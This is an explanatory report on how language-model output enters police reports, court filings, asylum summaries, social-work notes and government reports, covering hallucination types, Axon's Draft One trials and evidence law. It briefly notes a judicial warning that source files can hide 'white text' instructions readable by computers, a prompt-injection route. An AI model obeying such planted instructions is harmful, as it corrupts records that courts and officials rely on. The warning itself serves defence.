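# What happens when language model outputs enter official and legal records

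## Official records and how model-written text reaches them

An official record is a document that a court, agency, police force or auditor keeps and that others may later rely on as an account of fact or law. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft many kinds of official record, including police reports, case summaries, government studies, audit papers, court filings and judges' orders. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, gave a safety committee in Birmingham a report that mentioned a football match between West Ham United and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The safety committee had accepted the report. According to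 the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable twice denied to Members of Parliament that AI was the source, then corrected himself by letter in January 2026.

### Why readers trust a record

A record gets its standing from the people who make and keep it. A patrol officer has a duty to write up an arrest, the department files the report, and everyone who handles the case afterwards starts from it. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it shapes findings of probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, adds that insurers assessing liability, investigators of police misconduct and compilers of crime statistics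 also use these reports. Officers typically rely on their reports when they testify months or years later, and an officer who refreshes a faded memory from the report can no longer independently check it.

American evidence law builds this trust into its rules. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it. Two exceptions cover records, and both apply whether or not the author is available to testify.

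Rule 803(6) is the exception for what lawyers call business records, though it reaches any organisation with a regular activity. The party offering the record must show that:

- someone with knowledge made it, or passed on the information for it, at or near the time of the event;
- the organisation kept it in the course of its regular activity;
- making such records was a regular practice.

A custodian of the records can establish all this by testimony or certificate. Rule 803(8), the exception for public records, covers a public office's account of its own activities and matters that someone observed under a legal duty to report. In civil cases, and against the government in criminal ones, it also covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. In a criminal case it does not cover what law-enforcement personnel observed, so a prosecutor generally cannot use it to put a police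 report before the jury in place of the officer's testimony.

Under both exceptions, the opponent can still keep a record out, but must show that its source or the circumstances of its preparation make it untrustworthy. The older wording, which GovInfo (2013) reprints with the drafting committee's notes, did not say who had to show this. The U.S. Supreme Court has since amended Rule 801, which defines hearsay, effective 1 December 2026, but its order does not change the two exceptions for records.

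The committee's reasons for believing such records all concern the people who make them. For business records, it cited systematic checking, habits of precision formed through routine, firms' experience of relying on their own records, and employees' continuing duty to be accurate. For public records, it assumed that officials do their duty properly and would be unlikely to remember the details without a record. The committee's example of where this reasoning fails is a police report in which an officer records a bystander's account. The officer has a duty to be accurate but the bystander does not, so careful copying doesn't ensure that the account is true. New York's highest court held such a report inadmissible in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930). The motive for making a record also matters. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train engineer's accident report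 because the railroad had prepared it for litigation rather than for running trains.

A sentence supplied by a model has less basis than the bystander's, since the bystander at least saw something. If the officer reads the sentence, knows from the scene that it is true and signs, the officer's knowledge and duty support it. If the officer only skims it, nobody's knowledge or duty supports it, and a reader can't tell this from the filed page.

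A judge reads a brief filed in court as argument, so the hearsay exceptions do not apply, and the judge relies on the lawyer's professional duty instead. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary reminds judges in England and Wales that legal representatives must ensure that what they put before a court is accurate, and that judges are personally responsible for what is issued in their names.

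### How a model produces text

A language model is a statistical program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. When it receives a request, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one of the more likely candidates, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the prediction with the longer text until the answer is complete. Further training makes the model follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, but it still produces text one piece at a time. This process doesn't involve checking a register of real cases or a log of what happened at a scene. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that a chatbot's answer is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate one.

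A legal citation follows a fixed format of party names, volume number, series of law reports, page and year. A model trained on many citations can fill in each part plausibly whether or not the case exists. The invented football match similarly came with an opponent, a competition and a date, 9 November 2023. Training can also reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know". Sometimes the error starts in the user's question, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often don't correct a user's mistaken legal assumptions.

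Many products add retrieval (the "RAG" of that title, for retrieval-augmented generation). Software first searches a store of documents, such as a case-law database or an agency's files, for passages relevant to the request, then adds them to the model's input. A good passage makes the model more likely to produce the right words and gives the reader something to check, but the model is still predicting text. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), retrieval fails when a passage is on topic but lacks the needed fact, when documents conflict, or when a model overlooks material in the middle of a long input. Systems that work in several steps can also carry an early false claim into later searches and build on it.

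How often this happens depends on the tool and on what is counted. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, and their 2025 article reported rates of 17% to 33%, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, gives a rough lower bound of about 8%. That estimate is based on a sample of only 25 statements that an automated judge had marked as unsupported, about 40% of which were false alarms. The figures are not directly comparable, because Magesh and colleagues counted answers to queries while the Canadian test counted single statements. Today's models are also stronger than those behind the 2025 article.

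### The kinds of error

A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that its sources, or the world, do not support. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) defines it almost the same way, as "fluent output unfaithful to source or world knowledge". What a source supports can differ from what is true. A case summary that adds a true fact from outside the file is still wrong as a summary of the file. If a witness was mistaken, a faithful summary of the testimony will contain a falsehood, but that falsehood is not a hallucination.

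| Error | What it is | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | A cited case, statute or study that does not exist | A search for the citation |
| False quotation | Words in quotation marks that the cited source, though real, does not contain | The text of the source |
| Misrepresented authority | A real source cited for something it does not say | Reading the source with understanding |
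| Invented fact | An event, person or detail with no basis in the source material | The recording, the notes or a witness |
| Omission | A material fact in the source that the draft leaves out | Going through the source; the draft holds no trace |
| Inference written as observation | A conclusion in words that present it as something seen or heard | Asking who observed it, and how |

Different kinds of citation error tend to occur together. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresentation for that case. The taxonomy in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which draws on court decisions, also includes case names joined to the volume and page of a different case, and correct citations that give the wrong page for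 the passage. Both of these errors involve real cases, so checking only that a case exists will not catch them. That check also misses misrepresentation, which, according to *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), usually takes the form of a confident claim beside a citation that does not support it.

Errors of fact can be very small. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told a report-writing system that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but gave no reason. In the system's draft, the victim had refused transport. Whether this is an invented fact or an inference written as an observation, it may make a reader trust the victim's account less.

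People also make these errors without a language model. The West Midlands report gave the number of police officers on duty in Amsterdam for an earlier Maccabi match as 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200, and the chief constable later admitted to the Home Affairs Committee that the 5,000 figure was a "professional assumption".

### The route of a document

Usually, a model drafts text from source material, people edit, sign and file it, and others then rely on it. If anyone finds a mistake, the record is corrected. Before any correction, each person in this sequence tends to see less of the source material than the person before.

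Whoever holds the source material can see the most, provided it survives. The Birmingham report drew partly on an online meeting with Dutch police on 1 October 2025. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Source files can also contain "white text", instructions that a computer can read but a person cannot see, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns about.

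The person who prompts the model sees the request and the draft, and can open the sources. An invented fact is easiest to catch at this stage. For example, a look at the fixture list would have shown that the West Ham match was invented. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced in August 2026 that it was examining an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

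An editor who receives only the draft sees finished prose. The Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and were working in a university exercise, so the result points to a risk but doesn't measure how often officers miss such errors on the job. In Birmingham, the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report, and some of its contents never went through the force's intelligence unit.

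The signer takes responsibility for a document's content, no matter who or what drafted it. A signer who was at the scene can compare the draft with what they remember, but a superior approving a subordinate's work must rely on the draft and the subordinate. The most senior level of the force appears to have approved the Birmingham report. Once a document is signed and filed, a clerk can check whether it is complete and on time but has little means of judging whether it is true.

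Later readers see a signed document from a body they trust. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on sports grounds, first advised a ban on Maccabi's fans on 16 October. That was eight days before it considered the report with the invented match, so the match cannot explain the first decision. But the group then used the report to reconsider the ban, and the ban stood. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police enough when the events in Amsterdam were publicly recorded. A judge reading a brief is better placed because the opposing lawyer has every reason to check it.

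Correction starts when somebody checks the source. *The Sunday Times* did so in November by asking Dutch police about claims in the report. The chief constable attributed the mention of the West Ham match first to "social media scraping" and then to a Google search. By the second hearing, on 6 January, the sentence about the match had reached Parliament, and people inside the force knew it came from Copilot but had not told him.

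### Signed text and stand-alone output

When an officer has a model draft a crash report, then reads and signs it, the report becomes the officer's statement. Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion, and signing the report makes the officer that person. Opposing counsel can call the officer, ask what the officer saw and compare the answer with the report. The hearsay exceptions apply as usual, including the requirement for someone with knowledge. If the officer is a party to the case, the report is not hearsay when the other side offers it against the officer, because the officer adopted it by signing.

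A party might instead give a model photographs of the crash and offer its answer as proof of how fast the car was going. The rules define a declarant, the maker of a statement, as a person. No person has asserted anything here, so the answer does not fit the definition of hearsay and there is nobody to cross-examine. The dispute is then about authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Under Rule 901, a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it produces an accurate result. A court may also ask whether the method is as reliable as an expert's would have to be.

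A document can be both a person's statement and machine output. For example, an officer may sign a report containing a sentence based on nothing the officer saw, such as a distance that a model estimated from video. The signature makes the sentence the officer's own statement, but the officer cannot defend it from personal knowledge. Opposing counsel could challenge it as untested machine output, but only after learning that a model wrote it, which the signed report might not disclose.

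## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Axon, the world's largest producer of body-worn cameras, announced Draft One in April 2024. The software turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. Departments want such a tool because reports take up much of an officer's day. In a survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on them. According to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), 326 police agencies were piloting one such system.

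### From recording to signature

After an incident, the officer opens Axon's Draft One and enters the type of incident, how serious it was and whether there was an arrest. Speech recognition software transcribes the camera's audio. Axon's system sends the transcript and the officer's entries to an OpenAI language model, along with standing instructions, and the model writes a narrative in the officer's voice. According to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the narrative usually starts with the date, time and officer's name, then covers the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted, and the basis for suspicion or probable cause.

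Vendors keep their standing instructions to the language model secret. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led that study, objects to this in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science. The instructions help shape a legal document, yet neither the officer who signs it nor the department can read them.

The model leaves blanks in the draft where it lacks information. Axon's *Study Overview* includes a sample about a driver stopped for speeding in a school zone, with seven blanks marked "INSERT". One is for how the officer measured the speed, another is for why the officer gave a warning instead of a citation, and the last is for anything that happened after the recording ended. The sample also states, without leaving a blank, that the driver handed over the licence "without incident" and that the officer returned it after "a brief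 check". Probably no one at the roadside spoke those words. If the model worked only from the transcript, it inferred both details, perhaps because there was no argument on the audio.

The officer then edits the draft. Departments can require a minimum amount of the officer's own writing, and Axon can plant errors for the officer to find. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the product in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. According to its findings on Techdirt, officers can fill in the blanks in the draft or quickly delete them. Officers then sign an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it, and paste the text into the department's records system. When they close the window, the first draft disappears, a practice that California's SB 524 targets. Axon also told one Colorado department about a bug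 that had let officers bypass, at least three times, the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

Some competing products draft reports from facts the officer types or from the officer's spoken answers to the software's questions. The questions might reduce common omissions, such as a witness's phone number. Adams told Just Science that he knew of no evaluation of this kind of tool.

### What a transcript leaves out

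Draft One doesn't process the video. A transcript can't show that a man kept looking over his shoulder, that he was sweating, or that he raised his hands before an officer shouted at him. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argued on the same podcast that such observations often matter more than the words, especially when someone is lying. The transcript also leaves out anything the officer noticed but didn't say, including the reasons for becoming suspicious.

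Speech recognition can get words wrong, and the Federation of American Scientists says it is less reliable for people with accents and for speakers of African-American Vernacular English. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) cites evidence that a language model without specialised training, when used to clean up a transcript, can add more errors than it removes. A model can also misread an accurate transcript. The EFF asks what happens when a suspect says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. A draft could present that as agreement or as a confession.

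In Heber City, Utah, a police camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the drafting software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, this happened at a scene that police had attended. MotorBiscuit reports instead that officers had staged a traffic stop to demonstrate the software to reporters, and the frog appeared in the first draft. Nobody would believe that sentence, but a false one based on dialogue from a crime drama would be much harder to spot.

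Departments partly make up for the missing video by having officers talk more. The Manchester, New Hampshire, officers in the 2024 study learned to describe their actions and observations aloud and to give a full verbal summary on camera. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, said in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) that this habit makes reports more accurate. It also records the officer's perceptions before any draft exists. But mistaken remarks go into the transcript too, and an officer in a struggle has little chance to narrate.

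Software that analyzes the video might fill some of the gaps, but it also makes mistakes. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four such systems on 118 minutes of video from 27 publicly released British recordings. For the system that did best on most measures, the recording did not support 13.6% of the events reported, and 27.7% of utterances were attributed to the wrong speaker. A draft that attributes a suspect's words to an officer, or the reverse, can change the meaning of a whole encounter. The recordings were harder to analyze than those from a routine shift because they over-represented severe incidents and many came from edited news footage. No police force has used the system.

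### Does it save time?

When Axon launched Draft One, its press release quoted an officer as saying that the officer's agency had spent 82% less time on reports. Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then used the department's computer system to measure the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

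They found no significant difference in how long reports took. In the main analysis, which they had registered in advance, reports in the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was about 40 minutes, so the gap could easily be chance. A few extremely long times, presumably from officers who opened a report and finished it much later, made this average unstable. When they excluded the 5% of reports that took longest, the Draft One group was about three minutes slower, a difference that was also not significant.

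Analyzing the logarithm of the times is more informative because it reduces the influence of very long reports. The estimate and standard error from that analysis imply a 95% range from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial therefore can't rule out a saving of several minutes on a typical report, but it rules out anything close to 82%, or the 50% that Axon's website has advertised. A comparison of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect.

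A draft that appears in seconds may save no time because officers still have to edit it, and the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also enter details for every victim, witness, suspect and piece of property, and many already use templates for common incidents. Matthew Barter, a Manchester lieutenant and co-author of the study, said that it was easier for officers to type the report themselves, according to a Forbes article quoted by Techdirt. Axon has tried to automate the data entry with another product, Form One, but an officer in Lafayette, Indiana, complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds took three minutes with an early version.

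Other departments have had similar results. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because checking the drafts used up the time saved in writing them, according to the EFF. A different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident in a 2025 evaluation, according to Adams, quoted by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation.

Many officers nevertheless say the software helps. According to Fortune (2024), Draft One took eight seconds to write a report that would normally have taken an Oklahoma City sergeant 30 to 45 minutes. The sergeant called the report completely accurate, and it included another officer's mention of a car's colour, which he didn't remember hearing. Rick Keel, the sergeant in the Heber City story, says AI drafting saves him six to eight hours a week.

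These accounts could be right for those officers, but people are poor judges of how much time they save. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time, although the computer records showed no saving for the group. Officers gave similar answers about the tool's effect on speed whether or not they had used it, which suggests that the answers reflected expectations more than experience.

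Adams told KQED not to give the trial too much weight, since it covered one agency, one outcome and one point in time. It also tested a system built on GPT-4, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2024. Drafts already take seconds, so producing them faster would hardly matter, but a better model could save officers time if its drafts needed less correction or if officers trusted them enough to stop checking. A trial that measured only time could not show which of these had happened.

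Manchester decided not to buy Draft One. Adams said on the podcast that the quoted price was around 11% of the department's budget after payroll, and that the full Axon package would have taken 23%.

### Are the reports better?

A department might still pay for Draft One if it improved reports. In 2026 Adams and co-authors published a triple-blind experiment using 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The 92 supervisors who took part were sergeants or above and averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports. They gave 354 ratings without knowing which reports involved AI.

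Overall quality did not differ reliably, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th on perceived accuracy. The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports lower on the other five dimensions, but the six results are not independent because the same people rated the same reports on all of them. Testing six dimensions also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

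The result is a reason for concern, and a larger study should try to replicate it. But it doesn't establish that the AI reports contained more errors, because a supervisor rating a report judges how accurate it seems, and a vague or oddly phrased report can be true.

The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports had used AI. They approved about 22% of reports in both groups, so nearly four in five human-written reports also fell short. That rate matches earlier estimates of how often a report passes on the first attempt. Adams pointed out on the podcast that complaints about incomplete, inaccurate and badly spelled police reports go back a century. A fair test of an AI draft compares it with the often flawed reports that officers actually write.

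Axon had run its own double-blind study earlier and reached a more favourable result.

| | Adams and co-authors | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 92 police supervisors | 24 experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion |
| Reports | 80, including 20 with Draft One | 118, including 59 with Draft One |
| Which officers used AI | Random assignment in one department | No random assignment |
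| Accuracy | Rated lower with AI | Not rated |
| Other ratings | No reliable overall difference | Better terminology and coherence; similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity |

Axon's reviewers scored each report from 1 to 5. Draft One reports averaged 4.20 for terminology, compared with 3.97 for officers' own reports, and 4.05 for coherence, compared with 3.75. Both differences were statistically significant. But Axon took its reports from customers who had agreed to share data, and kept only those of 150 to 1,200 words about certain types of incident. Officers who chose to use a new writing tool may already have been better writers, or may have used it for simpler cases. Random assignment makes these explanations much less likely in Manchester.

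The two studies also measured different things. Axon's definition of coherence included grammar, spelling and professionalism, which language models handle well. Adams and co-authors analysed the text by computer and found that the AI reports had longer words and were harder to read. A grammatical report can still be hard for a juror to read, and neither grammar nor readability makes a report true. In its summary, Axon credits the software with keeping narratives "factual and reliable", although its reviewers never rated accuracy.

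Axon also counted strong action words about suspects, such as "run", and found fewer in Draft One reports. The company suggests that this may better support the presumption of innocence. The change would be an improvement if officers had been exaggerating, but a milder verb is an error if the suspect did run.

Boehme and colleagues report that supervisors in Manchester said reports became better and more complete. But those supervisors were taking part in a trial of the tool in their own department, and the supervisors who rated reports blind did not see the same improvement.

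### Errors that get through

An officer who was at the scene should be able to correct a draft, but small errors, such as the nonexistent knife in the Carnegie Mellon editing exercise, are easy to miss. That project also compared three kinds of generative AI, and error rates varied by product and type of report. The organiser's account for the Federation of American Scientists does not give the number of errors in the drafts or the number that officers missed.

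Models can add false details to witness statements too. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* describes a British prototype called ADA that drafted a statement from an interview and wrote that a woman was of average height with brown hair, though nobody in the interview had described her. A false description attributed to a witness could send police after the wrong person, and the defence could use it at trial to attack an honest witness.

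Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, decided it was too risky to accept any police report narrative produced with AI assistance. Chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark told local police in a memo of 25 September 2024, which GeekWire obtained through a records request. Clark had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

Clark was concerned about the effect of such an error in court. If an officer has certified under penalty of perjury that the report is accurate and the defence proves that it isn't, the officer can blame the software. But Draft One keeps no first draft to show where the mistake came from, so the officer can't prove that it was an oversight rather than a lie. Prosecutors may also have to tell the defence about the error in the officer's later cases under the *Brady* rule, which requires them to disclose evidence that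 helps the accused.

Axon replied that it had adjusted the model to limit speculation, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. That answers the objection only if officers catch the errors. Clark doubted that they would, and the Carnegie Mellon exercise gives some reason to share his doubt. Axon's planted errors could help by showing which officers don't read their drafts, but the Federation of American Scientists memo warns that these errors are unlike the ones a model tends to make. An officer might learn to find the planted errors and still miss a plausible false one, such as a sentence about a knife.

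Other prosecutors have not gone as far. Daily Press reported in October 2026 that Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, Michigan, had warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardise cases and was drafting a policy on AI use.

### What an officer remembers

Editing a draft may also change what the officer remembers. Human memory absorbs later information, so a false sentence in the draft can become part of the officer's memory of the event. The ACLU therefore argues that officers should record their own recollection before they see any AI text. Otherwise, the draft may already have altered the memory that the officer uses to check it.

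Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether false details in an AI-generated report affect how people remember and perceive an incident. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their impressions of what had happened. The false details significantly impaired memory and changed people's view of the incident, especially among participants who identified strongly with the police.

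The researchers tried two safeguards: asking people to look actively for errors in the report, and showing them the body-camera footage. In the journal article, they call the safeguards "largely effective" at reducing the harm. In the conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they describe "partial protection". Under either description, the safeguards reduced the distortion but can't be assumed to have removed it. Both also take time, and an officer who watches the whole recording before signing could lose most of the time the software saved.

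The participants had read about the incident, whereas an officer would have been there. First-hand memory may be harder to distort, or stress may leave gaps that the officer fills from a confidently worded draft, and the experiment can't show which is true. The participants' situation was closer to that of supervisors, prosecutors and others who learn about a case from documents and then read an AI-assisted report.

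Adams and Quinn both argued on the podcast that officers remember an incident better when they write the account themselves than when they review someone else's text, which matters when a trial comes a year later. Quinn's worst case is an officer testifying that the AI wrote the report and the officer only signed it. Writing also makes investigators separate what they saw from what an informant told them, but a smooth narrative can give both the same weight.

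Adams suggests a way for police to use these tools rather than avoid them. Officers would begin with their own notes or a spoken account, have the model organise the material, and then review every sentence themselves. This would preserve their independent recollection but reduce any time saved, and nobody has yet tested it against ordinary Draft One use.

### Reports with almost no source material

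Officers can also use a general chatbot, which has none of Draft One's controls. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' conduct during a crackdown in the city. In a footnote, she described body-camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report. FOX 32 Chicago quotes her as writing that the agent gave ChatGPT a "brief sentence about an encounter and several images".

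A use-of-force report has to explain what the agent saw, what threat they perceived and why force was necessary. One sentence and some still pictures may show who was present, but they can't show the order of events or what the agent was thinking. To produce a full narrative, the model had to fill in the rest from what such reports usually contain.

In a footnote quoted by Above the Law, Ellis wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when compared with the video. Ellis found many conflicts between agents' accounts and the footage, but the footnote doesn't trace any particular falsehood to ChatGPT. In one example from ABC7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force*, an agent reported that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile". The video showed agents at least 30 feet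 away, who shouted at the protesters to move back and then fired pepper balls and tear gas without apparent justification. People can write false reports without a chatbot, but a chatbot makes it easier to produce a detailed one from almost nothing, and the detail can make it more convincing.

### Generative suspicion

American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause, a higher standard, to make an arrest. Prosecutors and judges usually read the officer's account to decide whether the officer had either one. Ferguson, a law professor, argues that AI drafting replaces suspicion based on the officer's account with "generative suspicion", in which the model helps write the facts on which the legal decision depends. The model can fill gaps in the facts with plausible details, and gaps in the legal basis with the kind of justification that a lawful stop would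 have. This could plausibly happen with Draft One, whose reports usually include a section on the basis for suspicion.

How serious the problem is depends partly on what a police report is for, and Ferguson contrasts two views. On the narrow view, a report exists to move a case along, and an accurate draft does that whoever wrote it. On the broader view, writing the report also makes officers account for their use of power. If a model writes the explanation, the officer can approve a reason without having had to produce one, so on this view even an accurate draft loses some of the report's value.

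Officers copied stock phrases from templates into police reports long before language models existed, and some of those phrases were meant to satisfy a court. But a model can fit a stock justification to the details of each incident, which makes it harder to recognise as stock. Ferguson expects the greatest effect in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation and many defendants plead guilty without a trial. In those cases, nobody may ever compare the report with the recording.

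The most direct test would take signed reports, some written with AI and some without, and check every statement against the footage. Researchers haven't done this on a useful scale. Mustafa and Husain note that evaluations of police tools have looked at adoption and time saved, and that none has checked whether each reported event appears in the recording. No study has measured how often officers on duty correct a model's errors, how well they remember an incident at trial after editing a draft, or whether AI drafts change charging decisions and guilty pleas. An ordinary department could do some of this work. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried a monthly audit that compares AI-generated reports with the video.

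## Case summaries, government reports and audit files

An officer who edits a draft police report was usually at the scene, but the people who sign case decisions, government studies and audit opinions work mostly from documents. They can check a model's text only by going back to those documents or asking someone who knows the facts.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In an asylum claim, the applicant's own account is often the main evidence. The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and an official at the UK Home Office has to weigh it before deciding the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools meant to speed this up. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript. Asylum Policy Search answers questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions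 in applicants' home countries. In both cases the official remains responsible for the decision.

The Home Office tested the summary tool in 2024 in two eight-week phases, at two offices that happened to be available. Sixty officials used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Officials in both groups logged their own times, covering 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The Home Office warns that the offices were not representative and that self-reported times may be wrong.

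Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups, found that similar proportions passed its quality check, and concluded that the tool had no effect on decision quality. But officials never saw the rejected summaries, so the trial can't show how a faulty summary affects a decision. The 23 minutes also leaves out the specialists' time. If the Home Office dropped their check and the error rate stayed the same, about one in eleven summaries reaching officials would be faulty.

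Finding the fault would take some work, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said they saved little time because of this. Only 42% of the 26 survey respondents thought the summary gave the right amount of information, although 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly.

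The policy search tool did provide references, and officials had to open the full country note before relying on it. In a separate trial with 50 users and a comparison group of 30, the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 25 of them while officials were writing decisions. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

A small error in a summary can matter a great deal to an asylum applicant. Tim Squirrell of Foxglove, which campaigns on technology in public services, told Computing that "Asylum decisions can be a matter of life or death." Officials often judge whether an account is credible by looking for contradictions, and a wrong date in the summary could create one. If the summary leaves out a threat that the applicant described, the official may suspect the applicant of inventing it later.

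The Home Office says the tool replaces no part of the process. In April 2026 the minister told Parliament that officials cannot use it to decide a claim (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). None of the 11 officials interviewed after the second phase thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because Spearing and colleagues' experiment with police reports suggests that people can absorb a false detail without noticing. It is also hard to see how the tool could save 23 minutes if officials still read the whole transcript with the same care, and if they read less of it, they are relying on the summary for the rest.

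According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, applicants are not told when officials use AI tools in their cases. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, worked with lawyers on an opinion about whether this is lawful. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes the lawyers as saying that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just indexing the evidence. On that view, an official may refuse a claim partly because of a document that the applicant has never seen and can't correct. The group believes the opinion opens the way to legal challenges, but it is legal advice, not a court ruling. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for the borders inspectorate to investigate independently, for the government to list the tools in its public register of algorithms, and for remedies for applicants already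 affected.

### Notes of social workers' meetings

Social workers in Britain increasingly use software that records a conversation with a client, transcribes it and drafts a note for the client's care record. The social worker approves the note. Managers, colleagues who take over the case and sometimes courts then rely on it. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using such tools, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity.

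The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, published a study of these tools in February 2026. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care. Many were enthusiastic about the tools. The benefits they described included less time on administration, better relationships with clients and a better work-life balance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

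Some interviewees had also seen serious errors. CARE's account mentions "gibberish" in records and false warnings that a client was thinking about suicide. Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often, and the interviewees disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were.

A false warning of suicide could lead to an urgent intervention that the client doesn't need, or count against a parent in a decision about a child. It may also stay in the file for years, and a new social worker would have good reason to take it seriously. Leaving out a real warning could be more dangerous and would be harder to notice.

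The social worker was in the room and can catch either error, but only by reading the note carefully while they still remember the conversation well. Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice* that the tools could give social workers much more time with clients, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. Employers hold social workers fully accountable for the notes, yet many social workers have had little training or guidance. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that there was no agreement about who was responsible for oversight, and that councils' evaluations focused more on efficiency than on the people receiving care.

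### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, in December 2024 to review independently whether its Targeted Compliance Framework was working as intended. The framework is the set of rules and software that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as looking for work. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, for a total fee of A$440,000.

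The department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code, but the errors came from other uses of language models. In a letter of 2 September 2025, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its team had used them for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project: shortening a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about unlawful welfare debts, and completing and formatting the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

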